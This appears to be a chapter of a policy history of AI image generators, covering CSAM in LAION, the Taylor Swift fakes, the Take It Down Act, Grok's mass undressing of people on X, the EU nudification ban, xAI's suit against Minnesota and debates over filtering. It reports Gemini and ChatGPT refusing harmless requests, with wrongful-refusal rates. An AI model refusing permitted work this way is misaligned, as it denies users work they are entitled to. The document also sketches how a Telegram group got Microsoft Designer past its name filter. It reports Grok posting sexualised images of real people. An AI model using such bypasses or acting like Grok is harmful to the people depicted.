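Thiel found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them. The total is about one entry in 1.8 million, but it is a minimum because many of the links had died and Thiel had not searched every entry. It also doesn't prove that these images taught Stable Diffusion to make sexual pictures of children. Thiel thought they probably had some influence, in addition to the model's ability to combine children with adult pornography, which was the danger Mostaque had cited in 2022. Thiel also worried that a model might learn the faces of particular victims from images that appeared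 in the dataset repeatedly.

LAION immediately withdrew LAION-5B and LAION-400M. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, without 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection groups, including the 1,008 Thiel had identified. When the 2021 audit found pornography and racist captions, LAION had only improved its labels. It probably went further this time because CSAM was already a crime almost everywhere, while pornography in a dataset was only embarrassing. No new legislation was needed.

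Models already trained on the data were harder to deal with. Thiel recommended that websites stop distributing versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked extra safeguards. Runway removed its original copy from Hugging Face in August 2024, but other people's copies stayed up.

### The Taylor Swift images and Microsoft's response

In late January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, formerly Twitter. The Verge reported that one post had more than 45 million views and stayed up for about 17 hours. X then blocked searches for Swift's name for a couple of days.

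404 Media traced such pictures to a Telegram group whose members used Microsoft Designer, a free generator based on OpenAI's DALL-E 3. Designer blocked prompts that named Taylor Swift, but members found that it accepted her name with "singer" in the middle. They also replaced sexual words with descriptions of the objects, colours and poses they wanted.

Microsoft said it could not reproduce the explicit pictures, but it strengthened Designer's checks, and the group's tricks stopped working within days. The scandal almost certainly prompted the change, since Microsoft itself connected the two. Microsoft could act that fast only because Designer was a hosted service.

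Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, had told the company about a way around DALL-E 3's safeguards in December 2023, the month before the Swift pictures spread. When they spread, he wrote to members of Congress. OpenAI replied that Jones's method did not bypass its safety systems, so fixing it might not have prevented the pictures. In March 2024 Jones complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, about violent and sexualised pictures. After CNBC reproduced some of them, Microsoft blocked several of the prompts, including "pro choice" and "four twenty".

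The White House called the Swift pictures alarming and asked Congress to legislate. On 30 January four senators cited Swift when they introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual fakes sue the people responsible. The Senate passed the bill that July, but the House did not vote on it before the session ended.

### The Take It Down Act

Congress first passed a different bill, the Take It Down Act. The House approved it by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The bill's sponsor, Senator Ted Cruz, often told the story of Elliston Berry, a Texas schoolgirl. In 2023, when she was 14, a classmate turned her Instagram photograph into a fake nude. Snapchat removed the pictures about nine months later, after Cruz's office intervened.

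One part of the Act makes it a crime for individuals to knowingly publish an intimate picture of an identifiable person online without that person's consent, whether the picture is real or a "digital forgery". If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must show that the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years for pictures of adults and three years for pictures of children.

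The other part applies to websites and apps that mainly carry their users' posts. They must remove a picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The FTC enforces these rules. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to prepare.

The Act covers publishing pictures, not making them. Suppose a man uses Stable Diffusion at home to make a fake nude of a colleague. He has not broken this law while the file stays on his computer, and neither has the developer of the generator or the person who shared a LoRA of her face. If he posts the picture on a social network, he may have committed a federal crime, and the network must remove it once she complains. She has to find the picture before she can complain, and by then other people may have saved it. Other federal laws already prohibited making or possessing a sexual picture altered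 to show an identifiable child.

So the Act largely followed Ryan Khurana's principle of punishing misuse and leaving general-purpose tools alone. But it also carried risks for free speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that platforms with only 48 hours to act on a request would remove lawful pictures rather than check them, and objected that the Act had no penalty for false requests. Trump had told Congress that he would use the law for himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online than he was.

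### What Grok allowed on X

The distinction between making and publishing became hard to apply to Grok, the chatbot and image generator from Elon Musk's company xAI, because Grok made images and posted them from its own account on X, which xAI also owned. Users could summon it under anyone's post.

xAI had already shown that it would allow more than its competitors. In August 2025 its video generator had a "spicy" setting, and a reporter for The Verge who tried it got a topless Taylor Swift without having asked for nudity. Then, in late December, a new feature let people edit pictures that others had posted on X. A man could reply to a woman's holiday photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini. Grok would post the result under her photograph, where her friends could see it. In 2022 he would have needed a suitable graphics card and some patience.

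The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, estimated from a sample of about 20,000 pictures that Grok made about 3 million sexualised pictures in 11 days, or 190 a minute. These were about 65% of all the pictures it made, and an estimated 23,000 appeared to show children. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) includes the figures that state lawmakers received.

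The researchers counted people in swimwear and underwear as sexualised, so many of the 3 million pictures contained no nudity. They also did not establish how many of the people had consented. The figure is therefore not a count of illegal pictures, but if only 1% were illegal fakes, that would still be 30,000 in under two weeks.

### Restrictions and inquiries in January 2026

Authorities in several countries reacted within days, and xAI restricted Grok in steps.

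| Date in January 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, gives X four days to explain how it protects users |
| 8 | The European Commission orders X to keep its internal documents about Grok |
| 9 | Grok's account stops making pictures for users who do not pay |
| 10–11 | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 | X announces that Grok's account will no longer edit real people into revealing clothing, and California's attorney general opens an investigation |
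| 26 | The European Commission opens formal proceedings against X |

The restriction of 9 January did not affect paying subscribers, and others could still use the editing button or the separate Grok app. The British prime minister's office complained that the restriction turned making unlawful pictures into a premium service. The restriction of 14 January covered paying users too. X also said it would block newly generated pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only in places where they were illegal. Reporters found that the separate app still removed clothing from pictures of people for some time afterwards.

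The Verge's article in August had embarrassed xAI, but the company kept its "spicy" setting. It restricted the Grok account only after governments had begun to threaten fines and block the service. Press coverage was also far heavier in January than in August, so the comparison can't completely separate the effect of bad publicity from that of government pressure.

Ofcom (2026) called the new measures "a welcome development" but continued to investigate whether X had assessed the risks before making a major change, prevented people in Britain from seeing illegal pictures, removed them quickly, and kept pornography away from children. Most of these duties concern what people see on a platform. Ofcom had also questioned xAI, but had not yet decided whether to investigate it as the maker of the generator. Ofcom had already fined one AI nudification site, but the fine was for lacking robust age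 checks, not for undressing people.

The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can also ask a court to make payment companies and advertisers withdraw from a site. Similar pressure forced Civitai to ban models of real people in 2025. In January, the British government announced that it would bring into force a new offence of creating intimate pictures of adults without consent, which would apply even if the creator never shared them.

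The inquiries moved slowly. Ofcom (2026) was still giving the "latest" on its Grok investigation on 14 October, nine months after opening it, so the investigation had apparently not finished. News coverage of that update, such as The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), focused on another problem. The European Commission does not seem to have announced a final decision on Grok by early December either. Opening the investigations may still have changed what Grok did, since X acted two days after Ofcom opened its own.

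According to Minnesota's brief, five children brought a class action against xAI, two Arkansas families sued over pictures of their daughters, and a British member of parliament sued over fakes that showed her drugged with chloroform. SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, had set aside more than half a billion dollars for these and other claims. In July xAI began suing some of its users, accusing them of evading Grok's safeguards.

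### The European ban

The European Union's AI Act did not yet explicitly prohibit nudification tools. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed amendments, mainly to delay and simplify the Act's other rules, but they did not include a ban on these tools. The member states' governments and the European Parliament both added one to their negotiating positions in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* called the ban "direct fallout from the Grok scandal" and credited a group of 57 members of the Parliament with pushing for it.

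Negotiators agreed on the package in May. Michael McNamara, a centrist member of the Parliament, said that EU law now explicitly banned nudification apps for the first time (Brussels Signal, 2026). The same agreement postponed the rules for high-risk AI until December 2027 and August 2028. Apart from the ban, the law mostly eased companies' obligations. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026.

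European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits offering or using an AI system that makes realistic material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A parallel rule covers CSAM, where consent is no defence. For a company that offers a system, the ban applies in two situations:

- The system is intended to make such material.
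- Such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, users can get it without significant technical changes, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

A website that advertises undressing people in photos is in the first situation. So is a site for consensual adult pictures if it has no reliable way to collect and show the consent of the people depicted. A general photo editor that undresses people whenever a user asks is in the second. If an editor normally refuses but someone tricks it with a clever prompt, it may be legal if the company fixes the weakness once it learns of it.

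The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, list safeguards a company could use. Most of these safeguards existed in some form in 2022, when developers decided for themselves whether to use them.

| Safeguard in the recitals | A voluntary version from 2022 |
|---|---|
| Data cleaning | OpenAI's filter for sexual and violent pictures in DALL-E 2's training data |
| Prompt guardrails | Midjourney's list of banned words |
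| Content classification and filtering | The output filter supplied with Stable Diffusion |
| Usage restrictions | OpenAI's refusal to accept uploaded faces |
| Abuse detection | OpenAI's automatic flags and account suspensions |

Companies don't have to use all of these, but their safeguards must match the current state of the art and demonstrably prevent the pictures or make them sufficiently unlikely. An optional filter like Stable Diffusion's would probably fail this test, because switching it off is hardly a significant technical change. Training the model on new pictures is more likely to count as one, although LoRA has made that easy too.

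Open models were the hardest case for the ban. In April, while the text was still under negotiation, AlgorithmWatch (2026) warned that the ban might go too far for open-source AI, and argued that developers who took proper precautions should not be liable when others misused their systems. The final text partly reflects this argument. Whether a correction is reasonable depends partly on how the company released its system, so developers cannot be expected to recall copies from home computers. But they must still anticipate easy ways around their safeguards. The AI Act also treats a model on its own as a component rather than a complete AI system, which leaves some doubt about whether the ban applies to people who publish only weights. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices do not cover the new ban.

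The ban is narrower than the outcry that led to it. It excludes realistic pictures of partly undressed people if no intimate parts or sexual acts are visible, so many of Grok's bikini pictures would have been legal under it. It also excludes cartoons, but it covers realistic images in fantastic settings, such as a lifelike nude of a real actress on Mars, if her face or body looks credible. Yokota (2026) points out in *What does the EU ban on nonconsensual sexual AI content cover?* that a public photograph does not amount to permission. The person must have agreed to the new picture.

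The ban on using a system does not apply to most individuals either, since the AI Act exempts purely personal use. A schoolboy who uses AI to turn a classmate's photograph into a fake nude would instead be subject to national criminal law.

Euronews (2026) reported that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and that national authorities can remove a product from the market. The higher figure is the limit for large companies, so one with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million. The AI Act uses the lower figure for small firms, so an undressing site with a turnover of €2 million could be fined no more than €140,000. Fines are a greater threat to companies like xAI than to many businesses that offer only undressing tools. Removal from the market matters more for those businesses, if the authorities can achieve it.

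### The nudification sites on the first day

On the morning the EU's ban on AI nudifiers took effect, nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still reachable from Germany and Italy. Mantzarlis (2026) reported this audit finding in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* for Indicator, a publication about digital deception. The sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their more than 38 million visits worldwide. Many could also turn a photograph into an explicit video, with a menu of sexual acts.

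To avoid undressing a real person, the auditors gave ten sites a lifelike picture of a woman or man who did not exist. None of the sites refused the picture because of its content. Eight began undressing the figure without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites' main precaution was a checkbox or warning in which users confirmed that they had consent.

The test does not prove that the sites broke the law, because the ban protects only identifiable real people. A site could in theory detect real faces and refuse them, though there is little reason to think that these did. Mantzarlis acknowledges this and suggests that regulators either inspect how the sites process uploads or allow tests with photographs donated for the purpose. It is also too early to judge enforcement after one morning. But companies had known since July when the ban would apply, and nearly all of these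 sites had stayed open.

At least two of the sites sent users' photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, the name of an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The sites also relied on services from Cloudflare and Google, and the auditors found advertisements on Meta for the platform behind one of the sites. European authorities may find these companies easier to reach than the sites' owners.

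### xAI's case against Minnesota

Minnesota passed a broader law in the spring of 2026. It forbids website operators, software developers and others to let users "nudify" a picture. The definition quoted in Minnesota's brief covers realistic pictures that show an intimate part not shown in an original picture of an identifiable person. State law counts the inner thigh and buttocks as intimate parts, so some bikini pictures could qualify. The penalty is up to $500,000 per violation, and victims can sue for damages.

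Only one of 198 legislators voted against the law. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before it took effect. Fortune (2026) said the case could test how far states can regulate AI under the Constitution.

xAI argued that the law restricted speech because of its content and prohibited far more than it needed to. It did not dispute the state's interest in stopping people from spreading such fakes, but it objected to the liability for a toolmaker. If users made 100,000 prohibited pictures, its lawyers calculated, a company could owe $50 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk’s xAI sues Minnesota over nation’s first AI ‘nudification’ law* (2026).

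If users entered 200,000 prompts for sexual fakes of real people and 0.52% succeeded, the rate in OpenAI's 2026 tests, the company would have let through about 1,040 pictures and could face penalties of up to $520 million. That figure is a worst case, but the legal risk is real because no filter catches everything. European law requires reasonable safeguards, a standard that a careful company can meet more easily.

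Reason's *Minnesota’s nudification ban could punish people over parodies and stripped-down selfies* (2026) also objected that the definition does not mention consent, so it seems to cover an adult who wants a nude version of her own photograph. The definition has no obvious exception for satire either, though its realism requirement would exclude most caricatures.

Minnesota replied that any free-speech right belonged to Grok's users, not to xAI. This is one of its weaker arguments, since American courts have often let businesses defend their customers' right to speak. Minnesota's argument about the scope of the challenge was better. xAI wanted the whole law suspended before anyone had enforced it, so it had to show that the law's unconstitutional uses outweighed its constitutional ones, and it had practically conceded that many uses were constitutional. The state added that xAI could adjust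 its tool and would at most lose money.

District Judge Donovan Frank sided with the state without deciding the free-speech question. He refused xAI's emergency request on 31 July in an *Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, and refused a longer suspension on 4 September. His main reason was that xAI had waited almost three months. To suspend a law early, a company must show that it will otherwise suffer harm that no later judgment can repair. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), Frank wrote that a company that really feared such harm would have acted sooner, and that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State". AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win the case.

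Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticised this reasoning while admitting that it was easy to cheer a ruling against Musk. It argued that a law that violates the First Amendment does so from its first day, no matter when someone sues, and that the Supreme Court has held that even a brief loss of free speech is irreparable. However, Minnesota had precedents on its side, as the federal appeals court for the region had recently required separate proof of irreparable harm even in free-speech cases. The state also pointed out that opponents of its ban on prediction markets had sued early enough for a ruling before 1 August.

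xAI then asked Frank to suspend the law during its appeal. He refused that as well, Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, reported. On 2 October the appeals court granted the request, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) noted. Courts do not usually suspend a law unless they see some merit in the challenge, so this was encouraging for xAI, but it did not settle whether the law is constitutional.

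| | Take It Down Act | EU ban | Minnesota law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | People who publish pictures, and platforms that carry them | Companies that offer AI systems, and professional users | Website operators, software developers and others |
| What it forbids | Publishing without consent, or failing to remove on request | Offering or deliberately using a system for such pictures | Letting users make such pictures |
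| Reasonable safeguards as a defence | Not relevant to making pictures | Yes, for general tools | xAI says it could still owe penalties for each picture |
| Maximum penalty | Two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child | €35 million or 7% of turnover | $500,000 per violation |
| Position in early December 2026 | In force | In force since 2 December | Suspended since 2 October |

### Which scandals the lawmakers cited

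The European regulation justifies its ban by citing developments since the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, including the widespread use of systems that make intimate pictures of people without their consent. It does not mention Stable Diffusion or any event of 2022.

Minnesota's lawmakers heard mainly from victims. At a hearing in February 2026, three women testified that a man they knew had used family and social media photographs to make fake sexual images of them and dozens of other women. One had learned of the images in June 2024. Another had missed two months of work and gone into debt while helping to identify the other victims. RAINN, an organisation against sexual violence, submitted written evidence that included figures from 2023 and 2024 and the estimate for Grok.

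The figures before lawmakers included the more than 440,000 reports connected with generative AI that the US clearing house for reports of child abuse images had received by June 2025. Bloomberg later reported that most such reports that year came from Amazon, which had found known abuse images in data it had collected for training. Amazon's reports are therefore more like Thiel's discovery in LAION-5B than like reports of pictures that people had generated.

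The American federal bills also grew out of later cases, Berry's for the Take It Down Act and Swift's for the DEFIANCE Act. Eshoo had left Congress by the time it passed the Take It Down Act. Her letter had described most of the problem correctly, but legislators acted when there were victims they could name and tools that millions of people could use without technical skill. The open release of 2022 may still have contributed to the later scandals, because it gave the makers of nudification tools a free model to build on.

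## 2023 to 2026: complaints of over-filtering and looser company rules

While lawmakers were imposing new duties on developers, some developers were loosening their own rules. Users had complained about refusals since 2022, when DALL-E 2 blocked prompts containing the word "shooting" and Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. In the following years, a generator that refused or altered a harmless request could embarrass its developer as badly as one that produced an offensive image.

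### DALL-E 3's looser and tighter filters

OpenAI released DALL-E 3 in October 2023 as part of ChatGPT, so requests went through the chatbot before reaching the image generator. In the system card, OpenAI listed five checks besides training-data filtering: refusals by ChatGPT, a classifier for users' messages, lists of blocked words, prompt rewriting and an output filter.

OpenAI loosened its filter on the training data, partly because the old one had removed so many pictures of women and partly because the company wanted more training data. It added narrower filters for the worst material, such as graphic sexual pictures and some hate symbols. In explaining the change, OpenAI cited Birhane and colleagues' 2021 audit of LAION-400M, which condemned pornography in training data, as evidence that such data sexualises women.

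Other rules became stricter, including those on public figures. In a trial with a small group of early users, about 3,500 pictures, or just under 2.6%, showed public figures. A prompt could produce one without naming anyone, for example by asking for "a famous pop-star". ChatGPT removed names from prompts, changing "Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii" to "a political leader on a beach in Hawaii", but the early version sometimes still drew someone recognisable. OpenAI therefore added refusals, a longer list of blocked names and an output filter for public figures.

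It tested the new checks on 500 prompts from the trial that were likely to produce a public figure. Only about 0.7% did. ChatGPT refused 33.8%, the image system blocked 29.0%, and the remaining 36.5% produced a picture without a public figure. Some of those users presumably asked for a politician and got a stranger, and a count of refusals would not include these cases.

OpenAI also set DALL-E 3 to refuse requests to imitate living artists. It wrote that it added this rule in response to concerns "within the creative community", so this is a fairly clear case of public reaction leading to a filter.

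The people in early users' pictures had been mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI had ChatGPT add more varied descriptions to prompts that did not specify what people looked like. ChatGPT sometimes did this where it made no sense, such as when it added "a middle-aged Filipino man" and a freckled white woman to a scene of tiny potato kings and their potato citizens. OpenAI published that example four months before Google made a similar mistake that many more people saw.

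### Gemini's historical pictures

In early February 2024, Google let users of its Gemini chatbot generate pictures of people with its Imagen 2 model. Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures of black Founding Fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier from the Nazi era, according to Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024). Gemini also often refused to draw white people. Conservative commentators and Elon Musk, whose company xAI competed with Google, accused Google of anti-white bias. Fortune (2024) reported that the pollster Nate Silver worried more broadly about giving so much power to a handful of AI engineers.

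Google stopped Gemini from making any pictures of people. Writing for Google in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Raghavan added that Gemini had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts.

Google's tuning of Gemini to show a variety of people worked for prompts such as "someone walking a dog", where variety makes sense because the user has not said who the person is. It failed on prompts that specify race, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog", which Gemini should follow. It also failed on prompts such as one for German soldiers in 1943, which are harder for software because the user has not mentioned race but the date and country nearly settle it.

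Raghavan also wrote that Google had been trying to avoid the mistakes of earlier generators, including violent and sexual pictures and depictions of real people. Critics in 2022 had objected that DALL-E mini drew only white male doctors, and Google's attempt to prevent similar complaints led to a different one.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff on 27 February that Gemini's responses had "offended our users and shown bias", and promised better testing and new product guidelines. The complaints almost certainly caused the pause, since Google had named them and acted on them within days. But the pause at first made the generator stricter, because users who had complained that Gemini would not draw white people could no longer generate pictures of any people.

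Pichai hoped to relaunch the feature within weeks, but it took six months. In August 2024, Google announced in *New in Gemini* that pictures of people would return with a newer model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying users and only in English. Google still did not allow realistic pictures of identifiable people, any pictures of children, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. The outcry had been about race and history, so Google could respond to it without lifting these restrictions.

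### OpenAI's new rules in March 2025

On 25 March 2025 OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, built into its GPT-4o model, and announced looser rules for it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the launch "a new high-water mark for us in allowing creative freedom". The company, which in 2022 had presented its restrictions on DALL-E 2 as a reason to trust it, was now advertising how much users could do.

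The largest change was that OpenAI now allowed pictures of adult public figures unless they asked to be left out. It had tried to stop every DALL-E model from drawing them. In the system card, OpenAI mentioned education, history, satire and political speech as uses that the old rule had blocked. Users could also generate hate symbols in a critical, educational or neutral context, if the picture did not clearly praise an extremist cause. For example, a swastika on a flag in a history lesson could be acceptable, but not an extremist recruitment poster. OpenAI generally allowed violence in art and fiction, though it still tried to prevent realistic and graphic violence in some contexts.

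OpenAI kept several rules in place. In *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), it promised to keep blocking sexual deepfakes and child abuse images, and the system card prohibited erotic pictures, extremist propaganda and visual instructions for making weapons. Users could not edit realistic photographs of children or make realistic pictures of public figures under 18. OpenAI also kept the ban on imitating living artists, which it called "a conservative approach".

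Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on how its models behave, explained the reasons in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). She wrote that AI company employees should not decide what everyone else may create, and that users always found good uses the company had not imagined. She also thought developers gave too much weight to possible harm and too little to what people lose when a generator refuses, since nobody complains about a joke or a lesson that was never made. Staff had asked themselves whether people needed better memes when some would use them to hurt others. Jang thought this was the wrong question because small everyday pleasures should not have to be justified against the worst case.

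She gave examples of refusals that were themselves insulting. OpenAI's model had refused to make a person in a picture heavier, or to make their eyes look more Asian. The refusals were meant to prevent offence, but they implied that something was wrong with being heavy or looking Asian.

Jang did not attribute the change to any particular critic, so the evidence of outside pressure is weaker than in Google's case. OpenAI had previously loosened rules after a launch, and it had received complaints about refusals since 2022. Its filters had also improved, and Jang wrote that more precise technical controls had made the looser rules possible. OpenAI had trained a reasoning model to apply its written policies to prompts and pictures. Because such a model examines the whole request, it has some chance of distinguishing a history lesson from propaganda, which a list of banned words cannot do.

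Willison (2025), who had been uneasy about the release of Stable Diffusion, wrote that Jang's point about who should decide had resonated with him. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), however, warned that a more powerful and less restricted generator would add to fears about deepfakes. It noted that politicians were already appearing in generated pictures, and suggested that these politicians had either chosen not to opt out or did not know they could.

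### How often filters refused harmless requests

OpenAI also published estimates of how often the new system wrongly refused a request. It tested the system with and without ChatGPT's own refusals, which came before the separate checks on prompts and pictures. The table shows OpenAI's scores as error rates.

| Source of the prompts | Harmful pictures, checks only | Harmful pictures, with ChatGPT's refusals | Wrongful refusals, checks only | Wrongful refusals, with ChatGPT's refusals |
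|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Software imitating testers | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Scenarios based on real use | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the outside testers' prompts, ChatGPT's refusals lowered the rate of harmful pictures by 1.6 percentage points but raised the rate of wrongful refusals by 8.5 points. The increase in wrongful refusals was largest for violent, abusive and hateful pictures, where context matters most. On 1,266 test cases of that kind, harmful results fell from 8.6% to 4.8%, but wrongful refusals rose from 8.3% to 20.5%. On 364 cases about erotic content, wrongful refusals rose only from 8.8% to 11.6%, probably because it is easier to recognise a request for pornography than to tell a war memorial from a threat.

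The rate was much lower, at 0.7%, for scenarios based on real use than for prompts from testers, who deliberately write close to the limits of the rules. This suggests that most people would seldom encounter a wrongful refusal. But the figures come from OpenAI, which also wrote the rules that defined a wrongful refusal. If it refused an erotic drawing under those rules, it would count the refusal as correct even if an artist thought the drawing should be allowed. OpenAI also did not say how many prompts in each set were permissible. If it divided the wrongful refusals by all the prompts, the rate for permissible prompts alone would be higher.

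OpenAI deliberately accepted some wrongful refusals. To enforce its ban on editing photographs of children, it trained a classifier to sort uploaded pictures into realistic children, realistic adults and pictures with no realistic person. In testing, the classifier found 97% of the 1,113 pictures of realistic children. But a fifth of all the pictures it labelled as realistic children, roughly 270, belonged in another group. Many were probably young-looking adults, who would have been unable to edit photographs of themselves. The error is large, but the choice is reasonable because missing a child would be worse than annoying an adult.

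OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (September 2025) gives similar figures for its video generator. In tests using thousands of prompts written to test the rules, the checks on finished videos wrongly blocked 0.9% of harmless material in the extremism and hate category, 3.0% in violence and gore, and 5.4% in self-harm. These rates are lower than those for pictures, but OpenAI used different prompts and did not include refusals by a chatbot, so the comparison does not show that Sora 2 was more lenient.

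OpenAI's two system cards for image generators in 2026 gave no rate of wrongful refusals. The first, *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, describes a test in which the company generated 3,112 pictures from prompts designed to break its rules. Of these pictures, 685 broke the rules. The check on finished pictures caught 598 of the 685, and the check on prompts caught 529. Together they caught 658 and missed 27. This is a useful measure of safety, but it does not show how often the checks blocked acceptable pictures.

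A second version of that generator, which reasoned about a request before drawing, broke the rules in 6.7% of pictures, compared with 22.0% for the ordinary version. OpenAI had trained it to turn a harmful request into an acceptable picture. That is probably less annoying than a refusal, but it can hide mistakes. For example, if a teacher asked for a wounded soldier at the Somme and got a healthy one, the mistake would not be counted as a refusal.

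Outside tests mostly looked for harmful pictures. In early 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate tried to make election disinformation with several popular generators and succeeded in 41% of its attempts, GZERO Media reported. Midjourney had the highest rate, at 65%. The pictures included Joe Biden in a hospital bed and Donald Trump in a jail cell. A few weeks later Midjourney restricted pictures of both men, and it then blocked GZERO's request for a picture of them shaking hands.

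The filters also remained unreliable as companies loosened and tightened their rules. In October 2026, researchers reported that they could fairly consistently get recent generators from OpenAI and Google to make nude pictures that the filters should have blocked, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026).

### Company rules in late 2026

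The main hosted services had quite different written rules by late 2026. Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* were the strictest on nudity and gore, and still banned both on 11 September, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. xAI's policy, published under the company's new name (SpaceXSI, 2026), took effect on 14 August and was the shortest on these subjects.

Google banned pornography and hate speech in Gemini but considered whether a request was educational, documentary, artistic or scientific. Search Engine Journal reported that a wider Google policy covered misinformation about democratic processes, with similar exceptions. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibited mass-produced campaign material, including pictures, for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure.

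The table compares the rules. The Sora 2 rules are from its launch in September 2025, and other rules from before 2026 have the year in brackets.

| | OpenAI, pictures | OpenAI, Sora 2 video | Google, Gemini | Midjourney | xAI, Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | No erotic pictures or sexual deepfakes (2025) | Filters nudity and sexual content | No pornography or explicit sexual acts, but context matters | None, including people in showers | No undressing of real people or pornographic likenesses |
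| Gore | Generally allowed in art and fiction, with limits on realistic graphic violence (2025) | Filters violence and gore | Nothing excessively gory (2024) | None, including blood and shootings | No specific rule |
| Public figures | Adults allowed unless they opt out (2025) | Not from a written prompt | No realistic, identifiable people (2024) | Nothing offensive or inflammatory | No deceptive impersonation or defamation |
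| Politics | No mass-produced campaign material | Filters some political persuasion | No misinformation about democratic processes | Nothing for campaigns or to influence elections | No specific rule |
| Hate symbols | Allowed in critical, educational or neutral contexts (2025) | Filters extremism and hate | No hate speech, but context matters | Nothing racist or derogatory | No specific rule |

OpenAI was stricter about video than about pictures. Six months after it allowed pictures of public figures, it blocked Sora 2 from making videos of them from a written prompt. Sora 2 could show a real person only if that person had agreed through the "cameo" feature. OpenAI said that realism, movement and sound made stricter rules necessary for video, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*.

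xAI's rules had become stricter. In January 2025 xAI told users that they were free to use its service "as you see fit" within a few limits, one of which was a ban on pornographic likenesses. The version of August 2026 left out "as you see fit" and added explicit bans on undressing real people, putting them in a sexual context, and portraying them "in a false light". Grok's mass undressing of women in January, and the investigations that followed, are the obvious explanation.

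Few of these rules specify exactly what a company will block. Midjourney's definition of gore includes blood, severed limbs and "pestilence", which would cover many religious paintings, and the company warns that its list of rules is not exhaustive. Google's promise to consider context is more generous, but users cannot know how context affected a decision. On Google's developer forum, a paying user complained in *Zero-Tolerance Policy on Photos Causes Silent Failure and Customer Churn* that Gemini had blocked photo edits without giving an error message or a reason.

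OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT Images 2.5 in September 2026 also show that the company still restricted some satire. OpenAI listed religious figures, religious satire and compromising fakes of real people among the subjects its safeguards should cover. It did not explain which satire it considered acceptable.

### The free-expression case and the reply

Most people who object to broad filters want to make legal, often political, pictures without a company's approval, rather than fake nudes. Boucher, a Midjourney user, complained in 2023 that the service had begun to block satire of American politicians as well as of Xi Jinping. He quoted its founder, David Holz, who had written that access for people in China mattered more than "your ability to generate satire". Midjourney states in its guidelines that its "decision making process is not a democracy". A private company is entitled to run its service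 that way, but if a few companies make most of the world's generated pictures, their preferences can limit what people make much as a law would.

People who study harm to those shown in the pictures have a good answer to complaints of over-filtering when the target is a real person. They can point out that someone shown in a degrading fake cannot undo it, while a user who is refused a picture can usually make a different one. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) examined 20,000 pictures made by Grok around New Year 2026. In 53% of them the people wore very little, and 81% of those people were women. Public figures appeared in only 6% of the pictures, so arguments about satire of the powerful have little bearing on most of them.

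The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem. Jang wanted fewer refusals but still supported stronger protection for children, and OpenAI kept its ban on sexual deepfakes when it loosened the other rules. The case for looser rules is strong when a teacher wants a swastika in a picture of a 1936 rally or a novelist wants blood on a battlefield, because nobody's privacy is at stake. Propaganda can still cause harm without showing a real person, but banning the symbol alone is a poor way to detect it.

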